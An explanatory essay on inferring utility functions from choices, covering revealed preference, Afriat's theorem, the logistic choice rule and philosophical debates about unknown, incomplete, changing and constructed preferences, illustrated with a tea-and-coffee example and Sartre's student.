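# Inferring stable utility functions from choices that are still forming

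## Preference orderings, utility functions and noisy choice

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose. Economists do this with shopping records, psychologists with laboratory choices, and AI developers with people's comparisons of AI outputs. Most methods assume that a person has a fixed ranking of the possible outcomes and that each choice is evidence about that ranking. This assumption is convenient but may be false. Someone who is still deliberating about a career or a medical treatment may have no ranking yet, and the ranking they eventually form may depend on how they deliberated. A preference can be unknown to its holder, incomplete, changing, or constructed in the act of choosing, and each of these makes it difficult in a different way to recover stable preferences from behaviour. The tools for stating the problem come mostly from decision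 theory and economics.

### From a ranking to numbers

A preference ordering is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person considers at least one of them at least as good as the other. If the person considers each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

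The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 1,000, because only the order of the numbers matters. Any increasing transformation of the numbers, such as cubing them all, therefore gives an equally good utility function. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

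Both conditions are open to doubt. Many people could not say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. In an old argument for transitivity, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that some sum of money is always worth paying for the next swap, whatever swaps she has already made. Even if it succeeds, it shows that cyclic preferences are costly, and people may still have them.

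### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry but carrying an umbrella, then wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

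Lotteries let us measure how far apart the options are in utility. We can offer the holidaymaker a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the two are equally attractive. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned it into a theorem in 1944.

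The theorem assumes that a person's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery that gives A with some probability and a third prize C otherwise never makes the lottery worse. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the person ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, for some utility function over the prizes.

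This utility function is much more tightly fixed than an ordinal one. Its content stays the same only under positive linear changes, which multiply every number by the same positive constant and then add the same constant to each. The holiday utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 can become 1, 4 and 5, much as Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up, because these changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, which are now meaningful. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so the numbers allow no comparison between people. Two people with identical utilities for the three cities may still differ in how much a holiday matters to them.

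Real people often break the independence condition. Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, many people take a certain $2,400 over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people take a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite. So a person can have settled, definite preferences over gambles without having a utility function of this kind.

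### Revealed preference

The theorem starts from preferences, but an observer sees only choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. Under what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who takes x when y is also on offer must never take y and leave x when both are on offer. The axiom still allows cycles of pairwise choices, since someone can pick a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c} without reversing any pair. Hendrik Houthakker later gave a strong axiom that excludes these longer cycles too. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) works out what the weak axiom can support on its own. In that account each pairwise choice has its own "local" utility function, and the usual methods for recovering a consumer's preferences may then yield too little information to be useful.

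In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed when a utility function can explain a finite record of purchases. Suppose the record lists the prices and the purchases on each trip to the market. Buying a bundle reveals a preference for it over every bundle that would have cost no more that day, and a strict preference over every bundle that would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences that includes a strict one. Afriat's theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that a record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best that the shopper could afford.

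For example, on Monday a loaf costs 1 and a carton of milk costs 2. A shopper buys one loaf and two cartons for 5, although two loaves and one carton would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one carton for 5, although Monday's bundle would have cost 4. Her choices reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

The proof of Afriat's theorem builds the utility function out of the record. It looks for a number u for each trip (the utility of what the shopper bought) and a positive number λ for each trip (roughly, what an extra unit of money was worth to her that day), such that for every pair of trips s and t:

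u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of bundle s at the prices of trip t − cost of bundle t at the same prices]

For the bread and milk, this would require Tuesday's utility to be lower than Monday's and Monday's to be lower than Tuesday's, which is impossible. When suitable numbers exist, they can be found by linear programming, a routine optimisation method, but many other sets of numbers usually fit too. The theorem also assumes that shoppers prefer more to less. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a constant utility function fits every possible record, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

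### A summary of choices or a cause of them

We can interpret a utility function that fits a person's choices in two ways. It can be a compact description of what the person did and perhaps will do, or it can represent a state of mind that existed before the choices and helped cause them.

Samuelson's early programme fits the summary reading. He wanted economics to start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he compared maximising behaviour with Galileo's ball, which rolls down an inclined plane as if to minimise a certain integral. Physicists can use that description to predict where the ball will go without crediting it with a purpose. Most philosophers and decision theorists prefer the mental reading, on which a preference is a judgment that explains choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences,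 economists too have largely not followed Samuelson in doing away with mental states, and he may have changed his mind later.

The two readings differ over completeness. Preferences are automatically complete if a preference is just a choice, since a person who has to pick something will, but not if a preference is a judgment, since a person can pick without having made one. The readings also differ over consistency. A guest who can stay for tea or go home stays for tea. On his next visit his friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. His choices violate the weak axiom, because he took tea over home once and home over tea once, but they make psychological sense, because he learned something about his host from the offer. The philosopher John Broome would remove the violation by describing the options more fully, so that tea with a respectable friend and tea with a cocaine user are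 different options. This is reasonable here, but an analyst who may always add detail can make any two options different, and then no choice ever contradicts another.

A utility function that fits someone's choices is therefore weak evidence of anything in their head. Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, that representation theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, cannot tell us what a person's utilities are. Proving that a function can represent someone's preferences does not show that the function exists in their mind. This distinction matters for choices that are still forming. On the summary reading, it makes little sense to ask whether a ranking existed before the first choice, because there was nothing yet to summarise. On the mental reading, this is an ordinary factual question, though choices alone may not be able to settle it.

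### Why a test of consistency is also a test of stability

Suppose a person picks a over b, then b over c, then c over a, all in one day, and is never indifferent between the options. A utility function would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible, so no preference ordering fits. Now suppose the third choice came a month later. The ordering a, b, c fits the first day, and the ordering c, a, b fits the later one. The three choices are the same, but they are now consistent because the analyst allowed a separate ordering for each date.

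The mathematics doesn't determine how often an analyst may assume a new preference ordering. An analyst who allows a new one every hour could probably accommodate the one-day cycle too, and one who allows a new ordering for every choice can fit any possible record. Revealed preference theory is testable only with the stability assumption, that one unchanging utility function lies behind all the choices in a dataset. When a record fails a test such as GARP, the person might never have had an ordering, or their ordering might have changed.

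Agricultural economists have used these tests to find out whether tastes have changed. Burton and Young (1991), in *Non-parametric Tests for Changes in Consumer Preferences for Meat in Great Britain*, asked whether changes in British meat and fish purchases since the 1960s reflected new tastes or only new prices and budgets. Their data were consistent with stable preferences, which means that one unchanging ordering could have produced the purchases but doesn't prove that one did. The tests can miss a change in tastes when spending grows quickly. If each year's budget would have covered every earlier year's bundle, and no earlier budget would have covered a later bundle, then later bundles are revealed preferred to earlier ones and never the reverse, so no cycle can appear however much tastes have changed. Alston and Chalfant, in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, reviewed these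 methods and paid particular attention to power, which is a test's chance of detecting a real departure.

Even when observed choices are inconsistent, it is possible to compute the smallest variation in tastes that would explain them. Adams, Blundell and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Prices versus preferences*, and applied it to tobacco to separate the effects of prices and tastes on changes in smoking. The result is a lower bound on how much tastes varied, assuming people had well-behaved preferences at each date. The actual variation may have been much larger.

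### The logistic choice rule

So far a single contradictory choice has been enough to refute a utility function. People misread labels and press the wrong button, however, and a usable method has to tolerate some error. The most common remedy in machine learning is the logistic choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality or, for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person picks a over b as

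P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(a) − u(b)]))

where exp is the exponential function and β is a noise parameter. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the person picks the better option more and more reliably. With β = 1, a utility difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × u).

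Under this rule, choice frequencies show the relative sizes of utility differences, which von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred from choices between lotteries. If someone picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 88% of the time, the utility gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so the analyst has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities by convention.

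The rule also resolves a puzzle about transitivity. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and seems to be indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. This could not happen if indifference were transitive. Under the rule, if utility falls evenly by 5 units from the first cup to the thousandth and β = 1, the drinker picks the better of two neighbours about 50.1% of the time, which looks like indifference in any realistic experiment, but picks the first cup over the thousandth 99.3% of the time.

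Allowing for noise can hide a change of mind. In the earlier cycle, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c and β = 1, the probability of seeing a over b, b over c and then c over a is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The model treats the cycle as somewhat unlikely rather than contradictory, so the analyst can attribute it to a slip without considering that the person changed her mind. The same problem arises over many choices. Suppose someone picks a over b every day for 44 days, reconsiders, and picks b every day for the next 16. The pooled choices favour a 73% of the time, so the rule infers a utility difference of about 1 in favour of a and an error rate of about a quarter. In fact, she never erred, and by the end she preferred b. The inference is wrong because the formula implicitly assumes that u stays the same over time.

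### Choices that follow one another

Many decisions come in sequences, in which each act changes what is possible next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, describes such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, and an optimal policy achieves the largest expected sum. For a driver, the states might be positions on a map and the actions turns, with a reward of −1 for every minute on the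 road. The optimal policy then gives the fastest route to the destination from any position. The logistic choice rule still applies, with the expected total reward after each action in place of u. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed behaviour a reward function that would explain it. In the standard set-up that function is the same at every step, so it cannot represent a driver who comes to care about the scenery halfway through the trip.

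## Unknown, incomplete, changing and constructed preferences

An office worker gets a drink from the same counter every morning. She takes tea for ten mornings and coffee for the next ten. The prices do not change, and both drinks are always available.

Pooling the twenty choices under the logistic choice rule ignores their order. If p is the probability of tea, the record has probability p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰, which is largest at p = 1/2. The estimated utility difference is therefore zero, as if she had been indifferent throughout and tossed a coin each morning. But a coin would hardly ever produce this record, because only one of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten teas and ten coffees has all the teas first. Pooling discards the most informative fact about the record, that she switched exactly once.

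The switch has several possible explanations. She might have liked coffee better all along and only just found out. She might have had no preference between tea and coffee. She might have preferred tea and then come to prefer coffee. Or the staff's wording of the question, or her own previous choice, might have created a preference she didn't have before.

### Four models of one record

An unknown preference is a fixed preference that its holder hasn't yet discovered. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models this case. A consumer has a fixed utility for each good but doesn't know it. Whenever she consumes something, she experiences its true utility plus random noise, and she estimates her tastes from all her experiences so far. If she consumes the goods one at a time, her estimate for each is the average of her experiences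 with it, and the variance of that estimate is the noise variance divided by the number of times she has tried the good.

Suppose tea is worth 5 to the office worker and coffee is worth 7, but she has never tasted coffee and guesses that it is worth 4, so she orders tea every morning. On the tenth afternoon a colleague hands her a coffee. She enjoys it and orders coffee from the next morning on, though her utilities were 5 and 7 throughout. What she learns depends on which goods she tries and in what combinations. If the coffee always came with a biscuit, she would learn the value of the pair but not how much of it came from the coffee. In the model, a surprise about one good can also change a consumer's estimates of other goods, so her evaluations can shift and look inconsistent even though her tastes stay the same.

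An incomplete preference is a ranking with gaps, meaning that for some pairs of options the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Economists represent it with a set of utility functions, where one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function ranks it at least as high. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) uses this definition. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests thinking of the result as the comparisons that several complete rankings share. Suppose the office worker cares about taste and alertness. For taste, tea scores 2, coffee 1 and hot water 0. For alertness, coffee scores 2, tea 1 and hot water 0. Both functions rank hot water last, but they rank tea and coffee in opposite orders, so her ranking has a gap between tea and coffee. She might take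 tea for ten days out of habit, and then coffee out of a new habit, without preferring either.

A changing preference is definite at each moment but differs between moments, so we model it with a utility function that depends on time. Suppose tea is 3 units better than coffee for the first ten mornings and 3 units worse afterwards. With β = 1, she follows her current preference 95% of the time, and the whole record has a probability of about 38%, compared with about one in a million if she tosses a coin each morning. This comparison favours the changing-preference model too much, because we chose the date of the switch after seeing the record. If the switch was equally likely to come on any of 19 mornings and in either direction, the probability falls to about 1%, still about 10,000 times higher than with the coin.

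A constructed preference did not exist before the question or choice that produced it, so its utility function has to include the question, the previous choice, or both. The staff might offer "something soothing" for ten mornings and "something to wake you up" after that, and each question might create a preference for the drink it brings to mind. Or her first choice might be a toss-up, and from then on the drink she took last might always be 3 units better than the other. With β = 1, she then repeats her last choice 95% of the time, and the record has a probability of 1/2 × 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05, or about 1%. The probability under the changing-preference model is almost the same, so the twenty choices give us no reason to favour either model.

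Researchers do not always use these words in the same way. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe shoppers who "construct" preferences while talking to an AI agent. In their model, however, each shopper has a fixed target item from the start and gradually becomes aware of which features matter, so the preferences are unknown rather than constructed. The fixed target lets them score the agents, since there would be no right item to find if the conversation constructed the preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it had the shopper's full preferences. After five turns of conversation with a simulated shopper who began with few of them, the two together picked the right item only 27.6% of the time.

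They also ran a study in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. When people were unsure, they stated a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. These answers fit the model, but they would look the same if the examples and explanations had created the preferences.

### Observations that would separate the models

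For the twenty-first morning, the pooled estimate gives tea and coffee equal probability. Most of the other models give coffee the higher probability, so one more ordinary choice would do little to distinguish between them. The table shows each model's predictions for that morning and for three less ordinary observations.

| Preference | Next morning | After she tastes more of both drinks | If the staff change the question | After a month away |
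|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Coffee, unless the latest cups disappoint her | Her choices move towards her true ranking | No effect | Coffee |
| Incomplete | Either | The gap remains | Her pick may change, but she still has no preference | Either |
| Changing | Coffee, if her tastes usually last longer than a day | No effect | No effect | Either, because her tastes may have changed again |
| Constructed | Coffee, if the question stays the same | Tasting may create a preference | Her preference may follow the question | Either, if the effect of her last choice has faded |

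New information is most useful before the record begins. Suppose we gave several cups of coffee to half of a large group of workers like her on the day before the first morning. If they hadn't known their own preferences, those workers would then order coffee from the start. If their tastes were going to change on the eleventh morning whatever they drank, the free coffee would make no difference. To test the effect of the question, the staff could vary it at random each morning. To test the effect of the last choice, they could stop serving coffee for a day. Someone who had already learned that she liked coffee would return to it the next morning, but someone whose preference came from her last drink might go back to ordering tea for a while.

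These tests do not perfectly separate the cases. A new question may give the customer information, for example if she takes "something to wake you up" as a hint that the coffee is fresh. She may also try other drinks during a month away. The cases can also occur together, as in *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023), where an investor's ranking has gaps and changes over time.

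### The small-improvement test

Incompleteness is especially hard to detect, because someone with a gap in her ranking may choose exactly as an indifferent person would. Researchers sometimes conflate incompleteness with indifference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) allows a person comparing two items to prefer either one or be indecisive, but it calls these preferences complete and writes indecision with the usual symbol for indifference.

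Philosophers test whether two options are equally good by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Incommensurable Values*, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the original careers are not equally good either. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of the argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

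The set of utility functions gives the same result. Suppose a better coffee scores 1.1 for taste and 2.1 for alertness. It scores higher than the old coffee on both functions but still lower than tea on taste, so the gap between coffee and tea remains. If she had been indifferent between tea and the old coffee, any improvement would have made coffee the better choice.

The test works poorly on noisy choices. Under the logistic choice rule with β = 1, a person who was indifferent between coffee and tea would choose the coffee 52.5% of the time after its utility rose by 0.1. An 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the 5% significance level would require roughly 3,000 choices. A larger improvement is easier to detect, but a large enough one would settle the choice even for someone with a gap in their preferences. In practice, the test therefore relies mainly on people's reported judgments.

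Another approach is to let people choose several options at once. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) analysed such choices and found that standard complete rankings explained the behaviour of up to 72% of participants well. Of those participants, 83% were indifferent between at least one pair of options. This suggests that many apparent gaps in people's preferences could be ties, at least for the options in that experiment.

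### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One objection to the small-improvement test is that one career may really be better, but the chooser can't tell which. The preference would then be unknown, and the apparent gap would come from ignorance. Ruth Chang replies in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with the example of someone who has just tasted a sharp coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea. Neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first, but not better than the coffee. She seems to have nothing to be ignorant of, since the question is only how the drinks taste to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she tries the tea, and Chang answered that we could replace the drinks with two dresses hanging side by side.

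This reply works well for drinks and dresses but less well for careers, because a person choosing between law and music has usually tried neither for long and could easily be wrong about which she would like. Chang replies that people sometimes study two such options thoroughly and still conclude that neither is better. She argues that anyone who thinks they are mistaken should explain why they make this mistake so consistently.

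Other critics think the cases show only that "better" is vague. Just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test does not rule this out, and Chang later agreed that the test alone does not. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue from the grammar of comparison that, for any two things that can be good at all, one is at least as good as the other. They think the supposed counterexamples entitle us to say only that neither is definitely at least as good.

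Chang answers the charge of vagueness by comparing how we could settle borderline cases and hard comparisons. If we had to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", we could toss a coin for a borderline man and have nothing left to argue about, but if we tossed a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, we would still have plenty to argue about. The reply depends on our sense that such arguments are about something real, which someone who thinks "more creative" is vague may not share.

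Chang concludes that some pairs are "on a par". Neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. She thinks one slight improvement in a sculptor can't make him incomparable with Mozart. Repeating this step up the series makes Mozart comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so that a single grain must be a heap. Chang thinks "comparable" is precise enough to avoid the puzzle, since two things are either comparable or not. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails.

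People can have complete preferences over careers even if some careers are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses two options as being on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. So if law and music are on a par, one person may definitely prefer law and another may definitely prefer music, without either making a mistake.

### Stigler and Becker's fixed utility function

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their account, people value what they produce from goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than the goods themselves, such as concert tickets.

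Their model of a growing taste for music has three parts:

appreciation today = M(time spent on music today, music capital today)

music capital today = h(appreciation on earlier days, education)

utility = U(appreciation of music, everything else)

In Stigler and Becker's model, the utility function U never changes. A listener builds up music capital, which is her skill and experience in listening. The more she has listened, the more appreciation she gets from another hour. Each unit of appreciation therefore takes less time, and she consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall had described this pattern as a taste that grows stronger with exposure. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria from each dose, and a user may take more heroin while getting less euphoria. Advertising changes how much people believe they get from a product, which works like a change in its price.

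We can apply the same method to any change of taste by replacing the time-varying utility function u_t(x) with a fixed function u(x, s), where the state s includes the person's history. The office worker's tastings, her last drink, the staff's question and even the date could all go into s. If this always works, changing and fixed preferences may differ only in how we write the utility function.

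The method is most useful when it restricts how history can matter. Stigler and Becker predict, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use of it only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce its use a lot. They also explain, without assuming that preferences differ by age, why older people adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings. Older people have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills.

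We can also test simple versions of the theory against the tea and coffee record. If every cup increased her appreciation of that drink, ten teas would make an eleventh more likely. If every cup reduced her enjoyment of it by the same amount, coffee would eventually overtake tea, but one or two coffees would then send her back to tea. Neither version produces ten teas followed by ten coffees. Stigler and Becker would look for an outside cause, such as an advertisement for coffee, rather than conclude that her tastes changed.

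But these predictions come from the assumptions about how capital builds up, not from the fixed utility function. If s can contain anything, including the date, then u(x, s) is another way of writing u_t(x) and can fit any record of choices just as easily. A commentator in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker define changes in taste out of existence. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its results. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

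A fixed utility function also implies comparisons that the choices may not support, such as whether the office worker is better off as a coffee lover with coffee than she was as a tea lover with tea. Adding 100 to the utility of every drink in the coffee-loving state could change the answer, but it wouldn't change her choice between drinks in either state. We could infer the answer from her choices only if she also chose which state to be in, knowing what it would be like. Stigler and Becker assume this kind of foresight when their music lover invests time in learning to appreciate music, but someone who tries coffee because a colleague hands her a cup hasn't chosen to become a coffee lover.

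The distinction between unknown, changing and constructed preferences still matters for s, because the state can change through experience, the passage of time, or the question itself. A seller who wants her to go back to tea should offer her samples if her preference was unknown, and ask a different question if the question constructed it. Incomplete preferences do not fit the scheme, because the function assigns a number to every option in every state and so assumes there are no gaps in her preferences.

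## Does deliberation start from a ranking or produce one?

A gap in a ranking matters most when someone has to choose between the options it leaves unranked. Jean-Paul Sartre described such a choice in a lecture in Paris in 1945. During the German occupation, one of his students came to him for advice. The student's older brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by escaping to England and joining the Free French forces. But his mother lived alone with him and had no one else. He would certainly help her by staying, but if he left, he might spend the war in a Spanish internment camp or behind a desk instead of fighting.

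Suppose the student thinks about this for a month and then leaves. He may have wanted to fight more than he wanted to look after his mother all along, and needed the month to discover it. Or the month's thinking may have produced that preference. He may also have left without ranking the two, so we can't infer a ranking from his choice alone.

### The argument for a prior ranking

One argument for thinking that he had a ranking all along has three premises:

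1. To deliberate is to compare options by what one wants.
2. A comparison needs a standard that the comparison does not itself produce.
3. A standard that always gives an answer is a complete and transitive ranking.

If all three are true, anyone who can reach an answer in every case by deliberating must already have a preference ordering. Few writers state this argument in full, but something like it underlies the usual economic model of choice. Rizzo (2013) points out in *James M. Buchanan* that economists usually treat a choice as the solution to a maximisation problem. The utility function comes from the person, the prices and the budget come from the situation, and only the calculation remains.

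### Standards with cycles and gaps

A standard can determine a preference between every pair of options without producing a ranking. Suppose someone compares flats by rent, size and distance from work, and prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of the three. Flat A has the lowest rent, then B, then C. B is the largest, then C, then A. C is the closest to work, then A, then B. A beats B on rent and distance, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and distance. These preferences form a cycle, so they don't rank the flats.

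Deliberators may also not need a standard that always gives an answer. The student has to settle one question this month, and he can do that without knowing how he would compare every other pair of lives. Economists usually defend completeness and transitivity as requirements of rationality, but according to *Reasons, rationality and preferences*, the standard arguments for both may fail because it is so unclear what "preference" stands for in the formal theory.

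The American pragmatist John Dewey thought the ranking comes last in deliberation. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of competing courses of action. It begins when a person's habits and impulses block one another, so he can't simply act. He then imagines acting on each one. The student pictures himself crossing into Spain, and then pictures his mother alone in the flat. Each scene strengthens some of his inclinations and weakens others. Deliberation ends when he imagines a course of action that nothing in him still resists, which is what Dewey means by choice.

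Dewey holds that people deliberate because they have "an excess of preferences" that they can't satisfy together. He calls the idea that they start without preferences "a great error", and describes choice as the emergence of "a unified preference out of competing preferences". At the start of the month, the student already wants to avenge his brother and to protect his mother, but he lacks a ranking that takes both into account.

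Sartre's own interpretation was more radical. He told the student that no moral doctrine could decide for him and that he was free to invent his answer. The philosopher Charles Taylor later objected that if the student could create his values by choosing, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of the claims on him void. He can't, because both claims weigh on him whether he likes it or not. This objection counts against the idea that the student starts from nothing, but not against Dewey's view that he starts with both claims and works out how to combine them.

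Dewey also distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable choices. In an unreasonable choice, one impulse grows so strong that it drives out every other consideration. In a reasonable one, the person finds an action that does some justice to all the competing impulses, though it may redirect each one. The student might leave in a rage about his brother, or he might leave after working out how his mother could manage and what his going would mean to her. The choice is the same, but in the first case his concern for his mother has only been crowded out and may return once he is in Spain. Dewey supports this account with observation and introspection rather than experiments, so it is best taken as a hypothesis about how people reach decisions.

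Isaac Levi, a later philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, thought that people often have to act before they have unified their preferences. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he represents a person in conflict by a set of permissible utility functions, which contains the conflicting functions and all their weighted averages. An option is admissible if at least one function in the set ranks it first.

Suppose the student scores his options for his mother's welfare and for the war effort. Staying scores 10 and 0, and leaving scores 0 and 10. As a compromise, he could stay at home and distribute leaflets for the Resistance. This scores only 4 and 4, because leaflets do little to win the war and his mother would live in fear of his arrest. If his mother's welfare has a weight of w and the war effort has a weight of 1 − w, the utilities are:

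staying = 10w

leaving = 10(1 − w)

leaflets = 4

Whatever the value of w, staying or leaving has a utility of at least 5, so distributing leaflets is never the best of the three and Levi's rule excludes it. But if leaving were impossible, leaflets would beat staying for any w below 0.4, and if staying at home and doing nothing were impossible, leaflets would beat leaving for any w above 0.6. The rule therefore lets the student choose leaflets when only one of the alternatives is available, but not when both are. No preference ordering allows this, because an option that is at least as good as each of the others is also one of the best of the three.

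When several options are admissible, Levi lets people use a secondary test, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. The student might stay only because leaving could put him in a Spanish camp. His choice would then not show that his mother mattered more to him than the war, because he would not have settled that question. Dewey and Levi therefore disagree about whether the student has ranked the two by the end of the month, and his choice alone can't show which of them is right.

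### Where the weights come from

Someone who thinks the ranking exists before deliberation can accept that the student's preferences conflict. On this view, each preference has some strength, and deliberation adds up the strengths, as physicists add up forces that pull in different directions. The total was fixed from the start, even if the student had to work it out.

Dewey thought that people often set the weights while they are choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a man buying a suit. He usually cares more about durability and cheapness than about style, but he will wear this suit to interviews for a much better-paid job. Suppose a plain suit scores 3 for durability, 3 for cheapness and 1 for style, and a fashionable suit scores 1, 1 and 4. With his usual weights of 2, 2 and 1, the plain suit wins by 13 to 8. If he decides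 that style should count twice as much as each other quality, with weights of 1, 1 and 2, the fashionable suit wins by 10 to 8.

One could reply that the man wanted a good job before he entered the shop, and that he gives style more weight because he thinks it will help him get one. On this view, his ranking of outcomes stayed the same and he only learned something about how suits lead to them, so his preference between the suits was unknown rather than constructed.

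This reply works when style is purely a means to the job. It works less well if the man expects to care more about style once he is rich and wonders whether to buy for his future tastes. He has to decide how much those tastes should count now, and neither his shopping habits nor his desire for the job determines this. Whatever he bought, we could assume that he had a hidden weight for future tastes all along, so this assumption would explain his choice no better than Stigler and Becker's fixed utility function does when its state variable can contain anything.

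The suit buyer adjusts the weights of qualities he already values. An older dispute is whether people can also reason about their ends, the things they want for their own sake. The traditional view is that they deliberate only about means. *The Psychology of Moral Action*, one of the Gifford lectures, attributes a version of this view to Aristotle, for whom deliberation finds the means most likely to achieve "a pre-desired end". Aurel Kolnai took the opposite position in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). If a person has one settled end and only wants the most efficient route to it, finding that route is a technical problem, just as the student could easily find out how to get to England. People have to deliberate when the route would sacrifice something else they care about, because they must then ask how much each end is worth to them.

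Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, questions whether Aristotle limited deliberation to finding means. Aristotle says that choices reveal a person's character better than actions do. Wiggins thinks this makes sense only if choices express different ideas of what the end of human life is. Someone who wants a good life usually has to work out what would count as one, which is different from finding a means to it.

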